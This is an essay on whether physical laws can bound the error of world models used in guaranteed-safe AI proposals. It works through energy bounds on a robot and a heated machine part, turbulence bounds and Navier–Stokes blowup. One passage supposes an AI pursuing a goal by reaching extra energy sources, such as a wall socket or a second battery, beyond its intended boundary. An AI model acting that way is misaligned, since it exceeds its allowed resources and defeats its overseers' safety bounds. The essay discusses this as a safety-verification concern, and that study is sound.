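# Can Physical Laws Bound a World Model's Error Where There Are No Data?

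## World models, error bounds and what it means to have no data

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for proving that an AI system will not cause a specified harm. Current practice mostly tests systems and counts how often the harm occurs. A proof has to be about a mathematical object. In these proposals, that object is a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's actions. If the world model is wrong, the system can still cause the harm even if the proof contains no mistakes.

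Engineers can measure a world model's error by comparing its predictions with observations. Some conditions have no observations, because they have never occurred or because nobody was measuring when they did. Any bound on the error there has to come from a general principle. Physics has the best-tested candidates: conservation of energy, mass and charge, the symmetries of the laws of nature, and the rule that both sides of an equation must have the same units. Each principle supports only some bounds, and those bounds depend on premises that new technology or unexplored physics can make false.

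### The guaranteed-safe proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and described its common structure. Each approach combines a world model with a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. The AI can stay a black box because the verifier has to approve its outputs before they take effect. In one of the paper's examples, an AI screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the specification requires it to reject sequences usable for making pathogens. Nearly all the difficulty is in the world model, which describes how molecular structure relates to disease.

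Their world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution expresses ordinary Bayesian uncertainty, where someone can defend particular odds. The set expresses Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability is justified, so the verifier must check the specification against every distribution in the set.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

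- Level 0: no explicit model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have audited in full.
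- Level 4: models that carry a formal proof of being sound abstractions of fundamental physical law.
- Level 5: no model at all, because the specification covers every possible world.

A coarse model is a sound abstraction if the outcomes it allows always include the coarse state reached by running the detailed physics. For a tank of water, the detailed state could be the positions and speeds of all the molecules, and the coarse state could be the temperature to the nearest degree. If the coarse model starts from the current temperature and runs for a second, the temperatures it allows must always include the one read off after running the physics for a second.

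At Level 4, the specification must itself require the system to stay within the domain where the physical theories used are valid. This requirement, here called the domain condition, matters a great deal where there are no data. It is needed because physics is unfinished, and Dalrymple and colleagues base their confidence on the view that current theories are accurate within certain domains. They expect the main obstacle at this level to be the amount of computation. They also allow mixtures, with strict models for the engineered parts of a system and looser ones for its interactions with people.

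Level 1 and Level 4 differ partly in what a user can inspect. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, notes that a physics simulator can come with an explicit statement of when it is valid, whereas a learned simulator relies on assumptions about its data and how it generalises. These assumptions are harder to write down, let alone check.

The largest attempt to build the machinery is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had improved faster than expected, which made a dedicated machine-learning team much less valuable. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million for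 that team into mathematical tooling, judged timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" less likely than before, and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme's managers also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, according to its ARIA page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The programme ends in late 2027. Theory teams are still working on languages for world models that "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. But a world model for verified software consists largely of the rules of a programming language and a processor, so the early results will probably test the proof machinery much harder than they test any model of the physical world.

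### How model error enters the guarantee

When a system takes action $u$ in state $x$, the state that follows is $f(x,u)$, and the state that the world model predicts is $g(x,u)$. The model error is the distance between them, $\|f(x,u)-g(x,u)\|$, in a stated unit such as metres or degrees. An error bound is a number that this distance provably does not exceed, given stated premises. For example, a planner can use a bound of 20 centimetres by keeping a robot's predicted path more than 20 centimetres from every obstacle.

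That works for one step, but over many steps errors compound, because the model starts each new prediction from a state that is already slightly off. If each step enlarges the existing error by 10% and adds a new error of one millimetre, the total can reach about 1.16 metres after 50 steps. Wang and colleagues point out a further problem, which is that an optimiser searching for good plans tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A planner can therefore choose actions for which the model is least accurate, so the average error over typical conditions is a poor guide to the error in its plans.

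Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for bounds that may fail with some small probability. If at each step the real outcome has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of falling outside what the model allows, and the verifier has proved that a property holds for $n$ steps relative to the model, then the property holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

Suppose ε is one in a million, which sounds strict, and $n$ is a million steps. At one step per second, those steps take about eleven and a half days.

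$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^{6}} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

A proof with no gaps, relative to a model that is right 999,999 times in a million, guarantees safety over those eleven days with a probability of at least 0.37. The actual probability may be far higher, since a wrong prediction need not lead to harm, but the proof doesn't establish that. Raising the guaranteed probability to 0.99 over the same period requires reducing ε to about one in a hundred million.

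The formula also holds only under a particular reading of ε, in which the chance of an error at each step is at most ε *given that no error has occurred so far*. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability of a run with no errors is $1-n\varepsilon$. In this example that is zero, because the errors might be spread so that exactly one falls in every run.

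Testing can provide a value for ε in familiar conditions. Supporting a value of one in a million at 95% confidence requires about three million independent steps without an error, drawn from the same conditions that the system will meet. Where no observations exist, testing can't provide a value, and any ε is a guess unless some other argument supports it.

### Four ways to have no data

Dalrymple and colleagues say we should simply assume that powerful AI will create novel situations. But "no data" covers several cases, and physical principles help much more in some than in others. A machine part that heats up as it works and is cooled by running water can serve as an example.

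In the mildest case, every quantity is familiar but a parameter's value lies outside the observed range. For example, engineers have run the part at 10 kilowatts and want to know its temperature at 50.

The next case is a quantity that nobody has measured. For example, a manufacturer gives the part a new coating, and no laboratory has measured how readily heat passes from the coating into water. Even if the governing law is completely known, it may be useless without that number. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

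Data can also be missing for a new arrangement of known parts. For example, fifty of these machines, each tested alone, might now share one pump. There would be many measurements of every component but none of the whole system.

The hardest case is a phenomenon governed by a law that nobody knows. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about 4 degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished within a few hundredths of a degree. No theory of the time predicted this, and there was no satisfactory explanation until 1957. Beforehand, this would have looked like the mildest case, because mercury was a known metal, resistance was a known quantity, and the temperature was only lower than before. Data from warmer mercury gave no sign of whether colder mercury would continue the trend or become superconducting.

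### Why data alone cannot bound the error

The mercury example is an instance of something general, and the general version has a short proof. Suppose that somebody has observed a quantity at $x = 0$, $1$ and $2$, that a function $f$ fits all three observations perfectly, and that the point of interest is $x = 4$. Now consider

$$h(x) = 1000\cdot\frac{x^2(x-1)^2(x-2)^2}{576}.$$

This function is zero at all three observed points and equals 1000 at $x=4$, so $f$ and $f+h$ both fit every observation but differ by 1000 at $x=4$. The same construction works with any other number in place of 1000. So whatever bound someone proposes for the error at $x=4$, some function fits the data exactly and violates that bound.

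More data between 0 and 2 do not help, and neither does assuming that nature is "smooth" in the everyday sense. Even if the whole curve between 0 and 2 is known, one can still draw a function that is zero up to 2 and climbs as high as one likes by 4, with no corners or jumps. A Bayesian analysis will return a finite range at $x=4$, but far from the data the width of that range comes mostly from the prior the analyst chose.

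Statisticians call the region where observations can occur, roughly, the support of the data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, show that the distribution of the data does not determine the target function outside that region unless one adds an assumption. They sort the assumptions in use into three groups: a formula for the whole range, such as a straight line; a general property that carries over from the observed region, such as smoothness of a stated degree or a repeating pattern; and a mechanism, such as a physical law. Their example of a mechanism involves the gravitational constant, which one can measure in a laboratory and then use to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. They contrast this with using a drug trial in adults to predict the drug's effect on infants, where nobody fully understands the mechanism and the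 extrapolation needs other support.

### From one observation to a bound

The second kind of assumption is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose that the world model for the machine part predicts a temperature of 38 °C plus one degree per kilowatt. The only measurement is at 10 kilowatts, where the model predicts 48 °C and a thermometer shows 50 °C, so the error there is 2 degrees. Now assume that the error changes by at most 0.5 degrees for each kilowatt of extra power. At 14 kilowatts, which nobody has tried, the error is then at most $2 + 0.5\times 4 = 4$ degrees. The model predicts 52 °C at that power, so the part stays at or below 56 °C.

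At 50 kilowatts the model predicts 88 °C and the bound on the error is $2 + 0.5\times 40 = 22$ degrees, so the part might reach 110 °C. If the harm is that cooling water starts to boil on the surface, at 100 °C, the bound no longer excludes it. With a limit of 0.2 degrees per kilowatt instead of 0.5, the ceiling would be 98 °C and the part would be safe. The bound excludes boiling only if the true limit is below 0.25 degrees per kilowatt, and the one observation does not show whether it is.

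Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, built a robot planner on this inequality: the error at a new point is at most the error at a known point plus the distance between the two points times the slope limit (Lipschitz constant). In their worked illustration, every point in the trusted region lies within 0.3633 of a training point, the largest training error is 0.1161 and the slope limit is 0.1919, so the error is at most about 0.186 anywhere in the region. They tested the planner on simulated models of a quadrotor and a robot arm. A rival planner that used the same learned models but did not use the bound could become unsafe.

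The method Knuth and colleagues used to get their limit of 0.1919 in general estimates the limit from data. It samples many pairs of points, records the steepest slope in each batch, fits a statistical distribution for such maxima, and takes a cautious upper estimate of where that distribution ends. The stated probability that this estimate exceeds the true limit holds only as the batches grow infinitely large. The samples also all come from inside the trusted region, and Knuth and colleagues point out that the limit can be larger outside it. Their planner therefore never leaves that region, which is a sensible way to run a robot but doesn't address what happens where there are no data.

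Other ways of getting the number have similar problems. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that a slope limit turns finitely many samples into a guarantee that allows no violations, and that such a limit exists for any function that is locally well-behaved on a closed and bounded region. But knowing that a limit exists doesn't give its value, and the machine part needs a value below 0.25.

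The steepest slope between any two observations can never exceed the true maximum slope and usually falls short of it, so an error bound based on measured slopes can be too small. The same bias arises in safe Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm tunes a machine while trying never to enter an unsafe setting. The related measure of smoothness there is the RKHS norm, a single number for how sharply a function varies. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that there is no known way to get a concrete upper limit on this norm from realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases. According to *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), finite data yield only an underestimate, and the rules of thumb that practitioners use instead invalidate the safety guarantees. The 2026 paper proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the approximation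 improves as samples accumulate. This method requires only a qualitative smoothness assumption, but it also requires samples, so it offers little for a region that has none.

Pfister and Bühlmann are more open about their assumption, which is that the function is nowhere steeper, in any direction, than at its steepest in that direction within the observed region. They also give versions for curvature and higher derivatives. From this assumption they derive upper and lower limits that equal the function where there are data and move apart with distance from the data. They also prove that some functions satisfying the assumption come arbitrarily close to these limits, so nobody can tighten them without assuming more. The limits hold only if the assumption does. It was false for mercury, whose resistance fell far more steeply near 4 degrees than anywhere in the range that earlier experimenters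 had covered.

A mechanism could justify a slope limit in a region nobody has visited, if there is independent reason to think that the mechanism operates there too. More observations from elsewhere cannot justify the limit, so this is where physical law could help.

### Sound models and vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous if it is true but too loose to exclude the harm in question. The ceiling of 110 °C at 50 kilowatts, for example, may be true, but it does not rule out boiling.

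A model is sound if its predicted set of outcomes always contains the true one, however large the set. The smaller the set, the more precise the model. A forecast that the part will stay between 0 and 500 °C is probably sound but imprecise. A forecast of 88 °C, give or take 0.1 °C, is precise, but it is wrong if the part reaches 98 °C.

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI often object that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Defenders reply that a guarantee needs soundness but not precision. They argue that one could guarantee that a virus will not infect people without simulating a human body, by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. The check would still be sound even though it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells. Dalrymple and colleagues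 treat human behaviour similarly. Their model lists a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to establish safety for all of them.

The defenders are logically right, but their reply shifts the difficulty to choosing which outcomes the model permits. A model that permits every outcome is sound in every possible world but proves nothing. The set of permitted outcomes has to be wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to exclude the harm, and where there are no data, nobody can check by observation that it contains the truth. Some critics doubt that any model of, say, human psychology could meet both demands.

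Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because an AI may predict well in the situations it exploits even if nobody, including the AI, can prove a bound on its prediction error.

### What physical law supplies and what it leaves open

The machine part is simple enough to show what a physical argument consists of. A conservation law states that the total of some quantity changes only by what crosses the system's boundary. For energy, with $C$ the heat needed to warm the part by one degree, $T$ its temperature, $P$ the power flowing in and $Q$ the heat flowing out to the water,

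$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - Q.$$

We can believe this equation holds at 50 kilowatts without running the part at that power, partly because of a symmetry. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the form of the laws unchanged, such as shifting everything in time. The equation contains no date, so a test on Monday is also evidence about Thursday.

But the equation has two unknowns, $T$ and $Q$, so finding the temperature requires a rule that connects them. Engineers commonly use $Q = k\,(T - T_w)$, where $T_w$ is the water temperature and $k$ is a coefficient that they get from experiments. An empirical relation that must be added to conservation laws to get a prediction is called a closure. The calculation also needs an initial condition, the temperature of the part at the start, and boundary conditions, here the incoming power and the water temperature. These values are specific to the machine,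 and people have to measure them or allow for a range.

Once the temperature settles, heat in equals heat out and $T = T_w + P/k$. With water at 38 °C and $k$ at one kilowatt per degree, this is the world model that predicted 48 °C and was 2 degrees too low. If the error comes entirely from $k$, its true value at 10 kilowatts is about 0.83. If $k$ keeps that value at every power, the error grows by 0.2 degrees per kilowatt, which is below the critical 0.25, and the part settles at 98 °C when it runs at 50 kilowatts. The mechanism therefore gives the slope limit that the data could not, but only by assuming, in the closure, that $k$ stays the same between 10 and 50 kilowatts. Conservation of energy does not require this.

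## What a conservation law can bound without observations

In *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2023) base their approach to AI safety on the argument that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They want chips, drones and DNA synthesisers to check a proof before they act. They compare the result to a law of nature, saying that such a chip could no more run forbidden code than the universe could run a perpetual motion machine. In a talk three months later, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the aim as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics.

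An AI must obey physics, but most of the harms people worry about break no physical law. Launch orders and pathogens are both physically possible. To prevent such harms, someone has to build a device that provably won't execute a launch order or make a pathogen. Such a proof treats the device as a computation, which real hardware only approximates, and Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the error of that approximation as a key challenge.

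This is again the problem of model error, which leaves open how much a physical law can rule out by itself, before any testing. Conservation of energy is a good law to try because its bound takes only a few lines to derive.

### The energy-balance bound

Draw an imaginary boundary around a system. Let $E(t)$ be the energy inside at time $t$, and let $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ be the amounts that have crossed the boundary inwards and outwards since the start. Conservation of energy requires

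$$E(t) = E(0) + E_{\text{in}}(t) - E_{\text{out}}(t).$$

The amount that has left cannot be negative, so

$$E(t) \le E(0) + E_{\text{in}}(t).$$

The energy that the system delivers to its surroundings has the same ceiling, because the system cannot deliver more than it started with and received. An outcome that requires more energy than this cannot happen. The bound needs no test data because the argument does not depend on how the system works, what software it runs or how it has behaved before.

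Such a bound can be useful for the water-cooled machine part, whose final temperature at 50 kilowatts depended on the unmeasured cooling coefficient $k$. If the part takes at least 50 kilojoules to warm by one degree, its average temperature rises by at most one degree per second at that power, even if no heat escapes. Starting from 38 °C, it needs at least 62 seconds to reach 100 °C. A cut-off that always acts within a minute will therefore keep the average below 100 °C for any value of $k$, as long as the water is no warmer than the part. Over an hour, the bound is too loose to be useful because it allows a rise of 3,600 degrees.

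Now take a robot with a mass of 50 kilograms and a battery that holds one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. It starts from rest and has no other source of energy. Its energy of motion is $\tfrac12 mv^2$, which cannot exceed what the battery held, so its speed is at most

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 3.6\times 10^{6}}{50}} \approx 380 \text{ metres per second}.$$

The bound of 380 metres per second on the robot's speed holds for any software and any arrangement of motors, including ones that nobody has invented. But it is faster than sound, which is too high to protect a bystander. To lower the bound to one metre per second, the designers would have to cut the stored energy to 25 joules, enough to run a 100-watt motor for a quarter of a second.

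The bound does exclude some harms, though. Heating a tank of 10,000 litres of water from 20 °C to boiling takes about 930 kilowatt-hours. The robot's whole battery would warm the tank by less than a tenth of a degree, so the bound rules out the robot boiling the water.

Engineers can tighten the bound on speed by limiting the rate at which energy flows. If a fuse keeps the power reaching the motors below 500 watts, then after one second the robot has at most 500 joules of kinetic energy and a speed of at most 4.5 metres per second. That is still a fast run, but the bound is far tighter than 380 metres per second. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes hardware limits of this kind on an agent's speed, force and reach. It compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips on current and cannot be stopped by argument. The proposal is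 still conceptual and contains no numbers. A hardware limit does improve the evidence, because manufacturers can test a fuse thousands of times on a bench even if nobody can test the robot in every situation it will meet. But the tighter bound depends on the fuse as well as on conservation of energy.

### What the bound takes for granted

The ceiling of 380 metres per second has four premises, and only one of them is a law of physics.

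The bound depends on conservation of energy. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise the theory. He is right in principle, but for a battery-powered robot, a failure of energy conservation must be among the least likely ways for the bound to go wrong.

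It is much easier to overlook a store of energy. If the robot's frame contains ten kilograms of aluminium, burning that aluminium in air would release about 310 million joules, some 86 times what the battery holds. Conservation of energy allows this, although solid aluminium is hard to ignite. The total energy of a 50-kilogram object also includes the energy equivalent of its mass, $mc^2$, which is about as much as a thousand one-megaton bombs release. The figure of 3.6 million joules therefore assumes that only the battery can release energy to the motors. Similar assumptions have been wrong in the past, notably before the discovery of nuclear energy.

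The boundary also has to be in the right place. A robot that finds a wall socket supplying three kilowatts takes in another full battery's worth of energy every twenty minutes. It might also pick up a second battery, or roll off a roof and gain speed from its height. An ordinary machine does these things only by accident, but an AI pursuing a goal might do them because they help, so whoever draws the boundary has to consider everything the AI could reach.

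The remaining premise is that the harm must use the energy that the bound counts. Boiling the tank does, unless the tank has a heater, in which case the robot needs only enough energy to press the switch and the power grid supplies the rest. Many of the worst harms work like this. Pressing a keyboard key takes a few thousandths of a joule, and sending a message that orders a dangerous DNA sequence takes very little more. Tegmark's examples in the talk were hacked nuclear codes and a designer pandemic, and limiting the AI's energy does almost nothing to prevent either.

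Energy limits are more relevant to the hardware meant to do the refusing. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker who spends enough energy can probably destroy any physical device, so they ask for designs that are provably safe against specified levels of attack and that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. A maximum energy is one natural way to specify a level of attack, but it is incomplete, because a drill can get through a case that would survive the same energy spread over its whole surface.

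### How loose the bounds are: heat in turbulent fluids

Mathematicians have worked for more than sixty years on energy bounds for problems more serious than the robot example. The best-studied case shows how far bounds derived from energy balances usually are from the true values.

A layer of fluid lies between a hot floor and a cold ceiling. If the temperature difference is large enough, hot fluid rises, cold fluid sinks and the motion becomes turbulent. The Rayleigh number, $Ra$, measures how strongly the heating drives the flow. It is proportional to the temperature difference and to the cube of the layer's depth. The Nusselt number, $Nu$, is the heat that crosses the layer divided by the heat that would cross if the fluid stayed still. Nobody can derive $Nu$ directly from the equations for turbulent flow, because nobody can solve them exactly.

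In 1963 Louis Howard bounded the heat a flow can carry without solving the full equations. Averaged over a long time, the flow must satisfy certain overall balances, such as that the work buoyancy does on the fluid equals the energy viscosity turns into heat. Howard considered all patterns of velocity and temperature that satisfy such balances, including those that don't solve the full equations, and looked for the one that carries the most heat. The real flow is one of these patterns, so it cannot carry more. In the terms used for world models, Howard replaced the true dynamics with a larger set of possibilities that is sure to contain them, which makes the model sound but imprecise.

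Friedrich Busse developed the calculation in 1969 and found that the maximum grows as the square root of the Rayleigh number. Howard and Busse had to assume that the turbulence was statistically steady. In 1996 Charles Doering and Peter Constantin removed that assumption and proved, for large Rayleigh numbers,

$$Nu \le 0.167\,Ra^{1/2} - 1.$$

Real fluids carry much less heat. In 2000, Joseph Niemela and colleagues reported that $Nu \approx 0.124\,Ra^{0.309}$ fitted their measurements of convection in very cold helium gas over eleven powers of ten in $Ra$.

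| Rayleigh number | Proved ceiling on $Nu$ | $Nu$ from the fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{9}$ | 5,280 | 75 | 70 |
| $10^{12}$ | 167,000 | 633 | 264 |
| $10^{15}$ | 5,280,000 | 5,350 | 987 |

Because the two exponents differ, the bound becomes nearly four times looser relative to the measurements with every thousandfold increase in the Rayleigh number. Later work has reduced the constant 0.167 considerably, but this lowers the bound by a fixed factor and doesn't change the exponent. The bound therefore still gets looser as conditions become more extreme, which is where people are most likely to need it.

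The measured curve might not continue at higher Rayleigh numbers. In 2012 a group in Göttingen reported that the exponent rises to about 0.38 at Rayleigh numbers around $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$. Other experiments have not shown the same change, and the disagreement persists. An engineer who extrapolated the older fit could therefore get a value well below the true one. Using the ceiling avoids that risk, but it means designing for hundreds of times more heat than is likely to arrive.

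Even this theorem relies on closures as well as conservation, because its equations assume that the fluid's viscosity and conductivity are constant.

### Bounds that cover every possible design

Some conservation bounds are much tighter. *Physical Limits in Electromagnetism* (Chao et al., 2022) reviews limits on what any object can do to light, such as how much it can scatter or how strongly it can make a nearby atom glow. Computers now design optical devices by adjusting the material point by point. There are far too many possible shapes to try them all, so designers want to know when to stop looking for a better one.

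A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Incoming light drives electric currents inside the object. Let $j$ be the overall strength of those currents. The power they take from the light is at most $aj$, where $a$ depends on how bright the light is and how much material there is. The power they lose as heat is $bj^2$, where $b$ depends on the material. The currents cannot lose more power than they take, so

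$$bj^2 \le aj, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad j \le \frac{a}{b}.$$

The power taken from the light is then at most $a^2/b$. This limit does not depend on the object's shape, so it applies to every shape made from the same amount of the same material.

For a material that loses almost no power as heat, $b$ is close to zero and this limit becomes too loose to be useful. Researchers fix this by also counting the power that the currents radiate. They can tighten the limit further by requiring energy to balance in each small region of the object as well as over the whole, then computing an upper bound that no solution of those balances can exceed. In many of the problems that Chao and colleagues review, the best designs known come within about a factor of ten of the limit, and sometimes much closer.

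This result is encouraging for one kind of missing data, a new arrangement of known parts. The bound covers every arrangement, so nobody has to test the new one. It works because the physics is simple and very well understood. The material responds in proportion to the light, and a laboratory can measure that response on a small sample. If nobody has measured the material, or if the light is intense enough to change how it responds, $b$ is unknown and so is the limit.

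### A limit on the total is not a limit at each point

Requiring energy to balance in every small region tightens the optical limits, because a balance over the whole object doesn't restrict where the energy collects. That location can matter more for safety than the total energy.

The robot cannot exceed 380 metres per second as a whole, but it could put all its energy into throwing a one-kilogram piece of itself. Conservation of energy allows that piece to reach about 2,700 metres per second, and a ten-gram piece could reach 27,000. The permitted speed grows without limit as the piece gets lighter. Bounding the speed of every part requires another premise, such as a minimum mass for anything that can come loose.

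The machine part has the same problem. After 30 seconds at 50 kilowatts, its average temperature is at most 68 °C. If all the heat had stayed in an outer layer with a tenth of the part's heat capacity, that layer would have warmed by 300 degrees, and the water touching it would have boiled long before that. This is unlikely in a metal part because heat spreads quickly through metal, but the energy balance contains no information about how fast heat spreads.

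### When the equations predict infinite speed

Fluid mechanics provides the most extreme example. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of a fluid. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with the density set to one, they are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ any outside force. Multiplying the first equation by $u$ and adding up over the whole fluid gives the energy balance. The pressure and the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ only move energy from place to place, so they cancel, and what remains is

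$$\frac{d}{dt}\int \tfrac12 |u|^2\,dx = -\nu\int |\nabla u|^2\,dx + \int f\cdot u\,dx.$$

Viscosity removes energy, and the outside force can add or remove it, so without that force the total energy can only fall. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether the speed at every point must also stay finite.

Scaling gave good reason to suspect that the energy balance could not settle the question. If a flow solves the equations without an outside force, so does a copy that is a tenth of the size and ten times as fast, with events happening a hundred times as quickly. Energy is proportional to speed squared times volume, so the copy has $100 \times 1/1000$, or a tenth, of the original's energy. Even smaller and faster copies have even less energy, so a limit on the total restrains them less and less.

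Terence Tao (2014) proved this suspicion correct in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*. He replaced the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ with an averaged version. The altered equation has the same energy balance and satisfies essentially the same general estimates, but some of its solutions blow up, meaning that they reach infinite speed in a finite time. A proof that the true equations never blow up would therefore have to use some finer feature of them, beyond the energy balance and those estimates.

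No such proof can exist, because solutions of the true equations can also blow up. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of this blowup found by one of the company's internal AI systems, along with a version that a computer can check. In OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force, confined to a limited region and a limited time, sets it moving. Its total energy stays below a fixed number, yet its speed grows without limit as time approaches 1.

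Near the end, the fastest motion is in a narrow spinning column. Fluid spirals inwards and leaves along the axis, and it spins faster as it gets closer to the centre, much as skaters do when they pull in their arms. Let $\tau$ be the time remaining and $h$ a fixed positive number smaller than 0.01. The column's volume shrinks like $\tau^{3/2-h}$ and its speed grows like $\tau^{-1/2-h}$, so its energy behaves like

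$$\tau^{3/2-h}\times\left(\tau^{-1/2-h}\right)^2 = \tau^{1/2-3h}.$$

The exponent is positive, so the column's energy goes to zero as its speed goes to infinity. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the speed rises a little more than a hundredfold, the volume falls by a factor of nearly a million, and the energy falls by a factor of between 76 and 100. This is the limiting case of the robot throwing ever lighter pieces of itself.

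The outside force was not essential to the blow-up. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, had proved blow-up for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations with no force. With Matei Coiculescu, they had done the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Both proofs have computer-checked versions. Tao describes the Navier–Stokes strategy as computing an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proving that an exact solution lies close to it. With no force acting, the energy balance prevents the total energy from increasing at any moment before the blow-up.

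Real fluids do not reach infinite speed, so the equations stop describing the fluid at some point before the blow-up. They treat air as continuous, although it consists of molecules. *Milenyum Ödülü Problemine yapay zeka imzası*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet that summarises coverage in *Nature*, cites an estimate by the applied mathematician George Karniadakis that this description fails once a vortex in air is about 70 nanometres wide, the distance a molecule travels between collisions. The assumption that air is incompressible probably fails sooner, because it holds only well below the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. Dividing the viscosity of air by 70 nanometres gives a speed of roughly 200 metres per second, and the speed in OpenAI's column is larger than this by a factor that keeps growing. The flow therefore starts where the equations are valid and leaves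 that range through its own motion, without ever violating the energy balance.

Engineers have taken the news calmly. Kovac reports in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that the blow-up scenario is so contrived that it almost certainly has no direct relevance to any real physical system. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that the equations describe the physics well enough within their regime of validity. That answer seems sufficient for designing an aircraft wing.

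A proof about everything an AI might do has to cover every smooth force, so it cannot exclude such a finely arranged flow on the usual grounds that it would never arise by chance. Under the domain condition, a guarantee based on these equations has to include a proof that the fluid stays slow enough, and its eddies large enough, for the equations to apply. A limit on total energy cannot provide that proof, but in two dimensions a limit on spin can. Without an outside force, the greatest rate of spin anywhere in a two-dimensional flow never increases, which limits the spin at every point and keeps the speed finite. This limit fails in three dimensions because the flow can stretch a spinning column and make it spin faster.

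## How symmetry and dimensional analysis carry a bound to new conditions

Conservation of energy bounded the robot's speed without any testing, but the bound was much too high to protect a bystander. A test usually gives a far tighter bound, which holds only in the conditions of the test. Symmetry and dimensional analysis can sometimes extend that bound to untested conditions, but they can't supply one if nobody has tested the system anywhere.

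### Carrying an error across a symmetry

Suppose a wheeled robot brakes from 2 metres per second while heading north. Its world model predicts that the robot will stop after 2.00 metres, but it stops after 2.05 metres, so the error is 5 centimetres. Nobody has tested the robot heading east.

Let $R$ stand for a quarter turn clockwise. The world respects $R$ if turning the starting state $x$ and the action $u$ turns the outcome by the same amount. The model respects $R$ if the same is true of its predictions:

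$$f(Rx,Ru)=R\,f(x,u),\qquad g(Rx,Ru)=R\,g(x,u).$$

Turning two points together does not change the distance between them. Therefore

$$\|f(Rx,Ru)-g(Rx,Ru)\| = \|R\,f(x,u)-R\,g(x,u)\| = \|f(x,u)-g(x,u)\|.$$

The error heading east is also 5 centimetres. The proof works for any transformation that preserves distances, such as a shift or a mirror reflection, and it applies to an upper bound on the error as well as to a measured value.

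Designers can build the model to respect the symmetry, but they can't ensure that the world does. The proof also covers only the conditions that the transformation can produce from a tested case. Rotating the robot can produce every possible heading but doesn't change its speed, so the proof can't extend a test at 2 metres per second to 4 metres per second.

### When the symmetry holds only approximately

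The laws of physics have no preferred direction, but $R$ has to rotate everything that affects the outcome, including the floor. Rotating only the robot may change the result. Mirroring only part of a system can also make a large difference. The molecule carvone has two mirror-image forms, and the laws of chemistry are, for practical purposes, the same for both. Yet one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because the receptors in the nose are not mirrored along with the molecule.

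Suppose, then, that the world respects $R$ only to within some distance $\delta$:

$$\|f(Rx,Ru)-R\,f(x,u)\|\le\delta.$$

The direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third, so

$$\|f(Rx,Ru)-g(Rx,Ru)\| \le \|f(Rx,Ru)-R\,f(x,u)\| + \|R\,f(x,u)-R\,g(x,u)\| \le \delta + \|f(x,u)-g(x,u)\|.$$

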